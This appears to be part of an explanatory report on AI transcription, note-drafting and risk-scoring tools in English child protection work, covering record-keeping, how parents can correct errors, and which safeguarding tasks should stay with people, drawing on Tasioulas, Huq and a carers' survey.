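A council therefore has to save the evidence as the work is done. To reconstruct a decision based on a drafted note, it would need:

- the recording, or the worker's original notes if she made no recording
- the unedited transcript
- the instructions, template and documents that the tool received, with the product and model version
- the first draft and the approved version, with the changes visible
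- who checked the draft, when, and against what
- the decision, with the decision-maker's reasons in her own words
- every later document that reused the text

For a risk score, the council should also keep the score as displayed, the data behind it, what it was meant to predict and the main factors that raised or lowered it.

With these records, someone could find out in a few minutes where the mention of the football match was lost. If it is in the recording but not the transcript, the speech recognition failed. If it is in the transcript but not the first draft, the language model left it out. If it is in the draft but not the approved note, a person deleted it, and the council should ask her why before blaming the supplier.

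Many councils will already have lost the first item on the list. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warns that some transcription tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. In Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, she describes a care case that relies on a note of a parent's suicidal thoughts. The parent says, "I didn't say that", and the court has no recording to check. The social worker may not be able to help much either. The Transparency Project notes that she could be giving evidence months later about a note she never properly reviewed at the time.

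Deleting the audio can also help people who are lying. A parent who did say something alarming can blame the software, knowing that nobody can prove otherwise.

Thirty days is particularly short for child protection. An assessment can take 45 working days, or nine weeks, so the tool might delete the recording of a first visit a month before the family sees the finished assessment. The joint procedure for police and prosecutors in England and Wales stresses keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it. But recordings of children describing abuse are extremely sensitive, and keeping thousands of them for years creates a new risk of exposure. JUSTICE wants judges, practitioners, regulators and people who have been through care proceedings to help set the standard. One reasonable compromise would be to keep the audio until the family has had a fair chance to read and challenge the record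 and any court case has ended.

### How a parent could get an error corrected

During a home visit, Maya's mother says she never leaves Maya alone with Dan overnight. The tool drops the word "never", the social worker doesn't notice, and the note records a serious risk that the mother denied.

She can't object to a sentence she hasn't seen. Her best chance of seeing it is in the social worker's report for the child protection conference, if she receives the report early enough to read it properly. Even then, she may not realise that software wrote any of it. BASW's *Social Work Policy Panel newsletter December 2025* (2025) records a speaker's advice that social workers should disclose AI use in any output, tell clients about it and let them opt out. This is ethical advice, and not every worker will follow it.

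She also has a legal right to ask for a copy of her personal data. The council normally has a month to respond and can take up to two more if the request is complex. It can withhold information about other people and information likely to cause someone serious harm, and it should use these exceptions to keep the mother's address from Maya's father. The conference takes place within 15 working days of the strategy discussion, so a month is too slow. She would do better to ask the social worker straight away for the note of the visit and to ask whether a recording exists.

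She should write to the council, quoting the disputed sentence, stating what she actually said, and asking it to preserve the audio. Data protection law lets her require the council to correct inaccurate facts. She can also ask it to stop using the sentence while it checks, but the council can refuse if it needs the information to protect Maya.

If the recording contains "never", the correction is easy. If the recording is gone, the mother has only her memory to set against the note, and the council may just add her version beside it. Opinions are even harder to correct. If the social worker had also written that the mother "minimises the risk from Dan", the council could accurately record that as the social worker's professional judgement. But if the social worker based that judgement on the faulty sentence, she ought to reconsider it, and the mother should ask her to.

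If the council refuses, the mother can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, or ask a court to order the correction.

By now the wrong sentence may be in the conference report, the chronology and the files of the school, the police and the health visitor. The council has to tell the organisations that received it about the correction, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A list of every document the text was copied into makes this much easier. The council should mark the old sentence as wrong but keep it, because without it no one could later see why the conference decided as it did.

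Correcting the file doesn't reverse the decision, so the mother has to ask the council separately to reconsider the protection plan. She can use its complaints procedure and then go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who can recommend an apology, a payment or a change in practice but can't overturn a court's decision. If the case is already in court, her lawyer can question the social worker about the sentence, and the judge will decide how much weight to give it.

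**Compensation.** She may well get no money. Data protection law allows compensation for financial loss and distress, but only if the council broke the law, and the council may be able to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the record accurate. A negligence claim is even less likely to succeed. In 2005 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that professionals who investigate suspected child abuse don't owe the suspected parents a duty of care. The judges feared that such a duty would make professionals hesitate to protect children. A court can award damages for a breach of her right to family life, but she would have to prove that the council interfered without justification.

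The mother's complaint may be the only sign the council gets that its tool drops short words such as "never". If staff correct only her file, the same fault could remain in other families' records. Before the software deletes the recordings, the council should check a sample of other notes against them. It should also report the fault to the supplier and tell any other family whose record turns out to be wrong.

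## Which safeguarding tasks should stay with people?

A record is hard to correct once other people have relied on it, so a council should decide in advance which tasks to give to software. The main arguments for reserving some tasks for humans are that records leave out much of a family's situation, that children disclose abuse to people they trust, that families deserve a decision from someone who can answer for it, and that social workers think through an assessment by writing it. Each argument is much stronger for some tasks than for others.

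### What the record leaves out

A model can use only what someone has recorded. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, and that this changes the nature of the decision. Suppose Maya's mother has missed three appointments because Dan took her phone. A model can count the missed appointments, but it has no record that Dan took the phone unless somebody found out and wrote it down. The decision then rests on how often mothers with similar records come back to the council's attention, rather than on whether she can protect Maya.

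*Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2023) summarises four studies of American child welfare with similar findings. Risk models use facts about individual clients that are easy to quantify, and leave out pressures that the system puts on families, such as constant monitoring of parents who have little say in decisions. Risk also rises and falls during a case, for example when Dan moves out a few days after a score is calculated, so Saxena argues that an estimate from any single moment will be biased.

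But people work from incomplete records too, and the supervisor who screens Maya's referral has never met her. Saxena acknowledges decades of research in psychology and medicine in which statistical methods predicted outcomes better than experts. Extra context can also mislead. A social worker who has met a charming father may give too much weight to his charm, which isn't in the data a model uses.

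*The problem of AI use in social work with children and families*, by Carey and Singh, describes an experiment in which Wilkins and Bennett compared ChatGPT's judgements on 12 anonymised cases with those of 581 social workers. ChatGPT was faster and showed some comprehension, but had a limited ability to grasp complexity and context. The social workers also had only a written description and couldn't visit the home, ask another question or notice a child's silence, so the experiment can't settle whether such judgements should stay with people. The need to understand context is therefore a stronger reason to keep decisions with people when those decisions draw on time spent with the family than when people already make them on paper.

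### Telling someone about abuse

Carey and Singh say that good work with children depends on trust, empathy, communication and an understanding of context, none of which a council can automate. Maya told her teacher, whom she sees every day, about Dan. A social worker might have to visit four times before Maya says what happens at night. On the first three visits, Maya may be finding out whether the social worker listens and comes back when promised.

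Carey and Singh offer this as a professional judgement and cite no comparison of what children tell people with what they tell software. Some adults find a therapy chatbot easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. A child who is afraid of getting her mother into trouble might likewise type something she wouldn't say aloud.

That is a good reason to let children make first contact by text, but a much weaker reason to let software interview them. Whoever interviews Maya has to ask what happened next without suggesting an answer, because a leading question could distort her account and damage a later prosecution. The interviewer also has to notice when Maya needs to stop, and make sure she has somewhere safe to sleep that night. If Maya confides in a chatbot and no adult acts, she may not tell anyone again.

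### A decision someone can answer for

The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that it matters who decides, even if software would decide just as well. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024), he considers whether AI could replace appeal judges and says that three things would be lost if it did.

Properly explaining a decision is one task that should stay with people. Researchers found that a model trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on whether there was snow in the picture. Its answers may have been nearly all correct, but snow was a bad reason for them. Similarly, a risk model might give Maya a high score because of her postcode, and a language model could then write a persuasive paragraph about her bruise. That paragraph might justify an investigation, but it would not give the actual reason for the score. Tasioulas thinks a judge's stated reasons should be the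 ones that actually led to the decision.

Another is answerability. A judge takes responsibility for her decision, and Tasioulas thinks even the losing side can value this. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she works with prefer a human judge to an algorithm even when they know the human might make more errors, though she herself prefers the algorithm.

The third is reciprocity, by which Tasioulas means that the judge and the parties recognise each other as able to reason about the same law. The parties make their arguments, and the judge's reasons show that she considered them. He compares this with Plato's two kinds of doctor. Those who treat free citizens discuss the illness with the patient and seek consent, while those who treat slaves prescribe without explanation and hurry to the next patient.

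People already answer for automated decisions in one sense, because someone designed the system and someone chose to use it. Tasioulas accepts that this is important, but says it is a different kind of responsibility from answering for an individual decision. A director of children's services can explain to all the families in the area why the council bought a model, but she can't tell Maya's mother why Maya in particular has to leave home unless she or a colleague has considered that question.

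The legal scholar Eugene Volokh rejects the whole approach. According to Tasioulas, Volokh thinks only the results matter, not the process, so AI could replace judges if expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. This objection is strong in child protection, because a child mistakenly left with a violent adult gains little from the fact that a thoughtful, answerable person made the decision. Tasioulas leaves open how much accuracy we should give up for answerability.

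Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosing cancer, but that in sentencing a criminal it also matters who decides. Safeguarding involves both kinds of question. Checking an X-ray for a healing rib fracture is like diagnosis, while deciding whether Maya should go on living with her mother is more like sentencing.

Tasioulas's argument also sets a demanding standard for the person who decides, who must weigh the evidence and give the reasons that persuaded them. A social worker who approves a score she can't explain doesn't meet it, because she gives the mother no more explanation than Plato's hurried doctor gave his patients.

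### Writing as part of the thinking

Lillis and colleagues estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate and says that writing is part of how social workers assess people and form judgements. For example, a social worker might type "Maya is safe with her mother because", find that she can't finish the sentence, and realise that she needs to go back and find out more. If a language model finishes the sentence for her, she may not notice that she had no answer.

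Tasioulas raises a similar, longer-term concern about judges. He argues that making real decisions develops skills that discussing hypothetical ones doesn't, and that people who lose those skills will be less able to scrutinise AI tools.

But the 68% also includes emails, phone notes and data entry, and typing a date of birth into a third form doesn't help a social worker understand a family. Social workers also think by talking to a supervisor or challenging a draft that seems wrong. The argument therefore supports keeping a few paragraphs of analysis with people much more strongly than it supports keeping the whole document with them. A social worker could write her conclusion and reasons in ten lines, then let a tool arrange the facts around them.

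Researchers could test how much it matters that social workers write the analysis themselves. They could show social workers the same recorded visit, have half write the analysis and half edit an AI draft, and a week later ask everyone to recall the evidence on each side.

### The case for handing over more

People who would give software a larger role point to how bad human decisions can be. In the American asylum system, which allocated cases to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Tasioulas takes the example from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who call such unwanted variation "noise". A judge may decide differently from one day to the next, some judges may be stricter than others overall, and judges may be strict about different kinds of case. Child protection supervisors could vary in all these ways. One might investigate more families in the month after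 a child's death, or be unusually suspicious of young fathers.

A conventional risk model gives identical cases identical scores, whereas a language model may answer differently when someone repeats a request. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, since it can make the same mistake about every family. Tasioulas also argues that some variation is acceptable when a case has several reasonable answers. Two good supervisors could disagree about whether Maya's mother would respond better to an offer of help or to a formal enquiry, but it is much harder to believe that 5% and 88% are both reasonable.

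Human decisions can also be prejudiced. Carey and Singh describe an assumption, often treated as normal in welfare work, that Black mothers are a risk to their children. They also describe a significant over-representation of Black children in care. They expect AI trained on past records to reinforce these patterns. It could, but the prejudice predates the software, so keeping a decision with people doesn't remove it. In the Colorado trial, access to a risk score appeared to narrow one racial gap in investigations, though the trial included few Black children. A council has to measure bias in both its tool and its staff before it can say which is more biased.

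Files can also be too long for anyone to read in time. Suppose a council has known a family for 12 years and holds 3,000 pages about them. At a minute a page, reading the file takes 50 hours. A social worker who has one hour before a visit will read the latest 60 pages. If a tool searches the whole file and finds a hospital admission from nine years ago, it has improved on what she could have done alone, even if the tool misses something else.

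Ministers most often argue that AI reduces paperwork. The Department of Health and Social Care cites the Swindon pilot in adult social care, where the average time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5 and administrative time fell by 63%. The AI tool particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language isn't English.

Saving 2.5 hours out of 4 is a cut of 62.5%, so the 63% may be the same saving reported twice. Meers and colleagues quote the same figure from another council, Sandwell, which tried out Magic Notes. The department doesn't explain how Swindon measured its 63%, so readers can't tell whether the match is a coincidence.

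The published figures also leave out most of what a council would need to know before copying Swindon:

- how many social workers and assessments the pilot covered
- whether the 1.5 hours includes time to check the draft
- how many errors and omissions remained in the approved assessments
- whether people received the right care afterwards
- what staff did with the hours they saved

That last gap matters because the argument depends on how staff use the time they save. A social worker who writes up four assessments a week would save ten hours. She could use them for more visits, but her manager could also give her more assessments. The department says that staff had more time to care for people, but it gives no count of visits. Meanwhile, the average assessment conversation became an hour shorter. Meers and colleagues cite a medical trial in which a similar tool reduced the time staff spent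 on documents without changing their time with patients, so note-taking tools don't necessarily shorten conversations. Swindon's results also come from assessments of adults' care needs, so they can't show what would happen on a visit to a frightened child.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks a right to a human decision may be the wrong thing to ask for. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines four possible grounds for such a right and finds that none justifies it in general.

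The first reason to keep a task with people is accuracy, but human reviewers can add errors as well as remove them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades their children deserved. If reviewers give in, the total number of errors rises. In child protection, parents who can afford a lawyer might get investigations dropped, whether or not their children were safe.

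A person may also want to take part in the decision and give her own reasons. Huq replies that if her information matters, a better model should take account of it for everyone. A third ground is that the state should give reasons and treat people as individuals. He points out that officials often act without giving reasons, and that designers make reasoned choices when they build a model. Finally, automation might harm society, such as by giving the state more power over individuals, but he doubts individual appeals would do much about that.

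Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that about 20% of the children to whom it gives a 20% chance of removal are later removed. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include fair procedure, privacy and equality as well. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his view as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

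Refusing a good tool can do harm. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective model for identifying defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city returned to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Testing a whole system, as Huq proposes, would also help families who never complain, because it can reveal errors they don't know about.

But a model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about Maya. Her mother needs someone to listen when she says that the software dropped the word "never" from her statement. Huq himself describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq would rightly want to fix the system, but the people running it first have to learn that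 something is wrong, and individual complaints are one way they find out.

Huq's own limits also rule out machine decisions in much of child protection. He says that machines should not decide where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision involves moral judgement. The models in Allegheny County and Colorado predicted removal from home, which is partly a record of what the authorities chose to do, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast could reproduce their mistakes. Deciding whether the risk to Maya justifies taking her from her mother also requires moral judgement as well as prediction. So even on Huq's view, a model might help rank referrals, but it shouldn't decide where Maya lives.

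### What carers thought of AI notes

Meers and colleagues surveyed 1,127 carers in England through Prolific, an online panel, to find out how people affected by needs assessments see these tools. They excluded 25 people who failed an attention check, leaving 1,102 responses. About half of the carers looked after someone who had had a needs assessment, and 10% had had one themselves. The researchers don't claim the sample is representative.

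Everyone read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three endings. In one, the social worker typed notes on her laptop. In another, AI summarised the recording, and the social worker reviewed the summary and corrected it where necessary. In the last, she used the AI summary without checking it. The carers then rated nine aspects of the process's fairness. This table shows some of the results, as the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

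| Statement about the process | Human notes | AI notes, reviewed | AI notes, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| Was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18 | 6 | −44 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 53 | 27 | −17 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 53 | 15 | −3 |

Review made a large difference. Unreviewed AI notes did worse than human notes on eight of the nine measures, the exception being collecting no more information than necessary. Reviewed AI notes did worse on three: privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting no more information than necessary. On the other six, the average ratings for reviewed AI notes and human notes did not differ significantly. (The article's text gives this number as five, but its results show six.)

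The carers in the second group read that the social worker had checked the summary and made corrections. In practice, social workers' checks are far less consistent, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that some spend only two minutes on them. The survey therefore shows that people value a careful review, but a council that provides a hurried one can't assume the same trust. The survey also didn't measure whether the notes were accurate. Answers might also be different for child protection, because Alex asked for help, while many parents under investigation did not.

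At the end, the carers wrote comments, from which the researchers identified four types of respondent:

- **Enthusiasts** thought the tools would save time, remember more and let the social worker concentrate on the person.
- **Cautious adopters** accepted them on conditions, such as consent and a human decision.
- **Pragmatists** had doubts but thought that stretched services would adopt the tools anyway.
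- **Resistant** respondents thought that software would miss tone, emotion and body language, and that it didn't belong in this kind of work.

The researchers don't report how many people were of each type. Even the enthusiasts wanted to keep human oversight. Many of the cautious adopters wanted the person being assessed to see and correct the summary too. That would add a reviewer who was at the assessment and knows what she meant, though someone would first have to remove anything unsafe for her to read.

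### Four tests for a task

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any task.

The more an error could harm a child or family, the more they need a person who can answer for the decision. For minor tasks, saving time may matter more.

**Can someone reverse it?** A council can correct a misspelt name tomorrow. It can't give a child back a year away from her mother.

Whether a task should stay with people depends partly on whether a reviewer can check the AI's output against a source. She can compare a transcript with a recording, but she has no such source for a judgement that depends on what a visitor noticed, or for an analysis she was supposed to do herself.

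Some safeguarding tasks succeed only if a child or parent trusts the person doing them, and even perfectly accurate software may fail at these.

A task should stay with a person if it depends on a relationship, or if an error would be severe and a reviewer couldn't reliably catch it in time. The rule doesn't add up the answers, because an easy check can offset the risk of a severe error, but a convenient tool can't make up for a lost relationship. The table applies the rule to nine tasks.

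| Task | Severity of error | Reversible? | Checkable? | Needs a relationship? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Low to severe | Yes, while the recording exists | Yes | No | Tool, with a person checking |
| Translation | Low to severe | A letter, usually; an interview, rarely | Only by someone who knows both languages | Sometimes | Tool for routine messages, interpreter for the rest |
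| Chronology | Moderate to severe | Yes, until someone relies on it | Entries are; omissions are much harder | No | Tool, with a link from each entry to its source |
| Drafting analysis | Severe | Yes, until someone relies on it | Facts are; judgement isn't | Partly | Person, with help on layout and wording |
| Ranking referrals | Severe for a child ranked too low | Yes, if a person soon reads them all | Partly | No | Tool may suggest the order |
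| Interviewing a child | Severe | Rarely | No, the interview creates the evidence | Yes | Person |
| Threshold decision | Severe | Partly | No | Often | Person, giving her own reasons |
| Removal from home | Severe | Lost time isn't | No | Yes, for the evidence | Court, except in an emergency |
| Closing a case | Severe | Only if someone raises a new concern | Completed actions are; real change isn't | Yes | Person who knows the family |

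Some of these ratings depend on how the council does the task. For example, a transcript is easy to check only while the recording exists, so transcription belongs nearer the bottom of the table if the council deletes recordings quickly.

The usual reviewer can't check a translation, even though translation seems as routine as transcription. If Maya's grandmother speaks only Urdu and the social worker doesn't speak it, the social worker can't tell from a fluent English translation whether she said "he shouts at her" or "he hits her". A phone call can fix a wrong time in an appointment message, but the council needs a qualified interpreter or translator for an account of abuse, a care plan or a court document.

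Using a tool to rank referrals is acceptable only if it controls just the order in which people read them. If a supervisor reads all 40 referrals the same day, a child the model wrongly ranks last waits a few hours. If she stops at number 25, the model's ranking has in effect determined which 15 children get no help that day. The council should therefore record how long the lowest-ranked referrals wait, and have someone scan the whole list early for obvious emergencies.

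A wrongly closed case can easily go unnoticed because no one from the council is due to visit afterwards. People could easily mistake closing a case for paperwork, since the council has usually finished its visits by then.

The line in the middle of the table, between arranging facts and analysing them, resembles the sliding scale the judge drew in the Cornwall case, and it is the hardest line to enforce. When a tool selects 30 events for Maya's chronology from a list of 400, that selection already involves a judgement about what matters. The social worker should therefore be able to see what was left out, and should search the file herself for anything that would contradict her conclusion.

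### Where people disagree

Some people would keep generative AI out of child protection altogether, at least for now. The Victorian regulator ordered a ban after finding that the department couldn't control how staff used the tools. That reason would no longer apply if the department could control their use.

Others would allow only administrative help. Josh MacAlister, the children's minister in England, says AI could take over some admin so that social workers can spend more time listening to children. Carey and Singh are more suspicious of AI but accept that it may help social workers organise information and identify potential concerns, the second of which goes beyond administration.

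A third group would let tools inform the decision itself, as long as a person is free to disagree. The Colorado teams worked this way. Huq would go further and let a well-tested machine make some decisions alone, where there is plenty of past data and no moral judgement to make.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers could find out whether social workers spend the saved hours on visits, whether they understand a family less well when they edit a draft, whether children say less when a device is recording, and whether a particular tool is more biased than the staff who use it. Carey and Singh should worry less if good studies showed that these tools reduced prejudice. Ministers should be less enthusiastic if the time saved led to larger caseloads.

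Better evidence would not settle every question about which tasks should stay with people. Today Huq and Tasioulas could agree that software shouldn't decide whether to remove Maya, but for different reasons. Huq's objection is technical, and a machine that could actually make sound moral judgements would weaken it. He was writing in 2020 about predictive models, before language models could write fluent moral arguments. Tasioulas would still object, because he thinks Maya's mother should hear the decision from someone who can take responsibility for it.

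People also disagree about how to weigh one kind of harm against another. A study might show that a tool leads to 50 more unnecessary investigations for each seriously injured child it helps to find. A council couldn't determine from the study whether that trade-off is fair, and the parents in those 50 families might judge it differently from the child.
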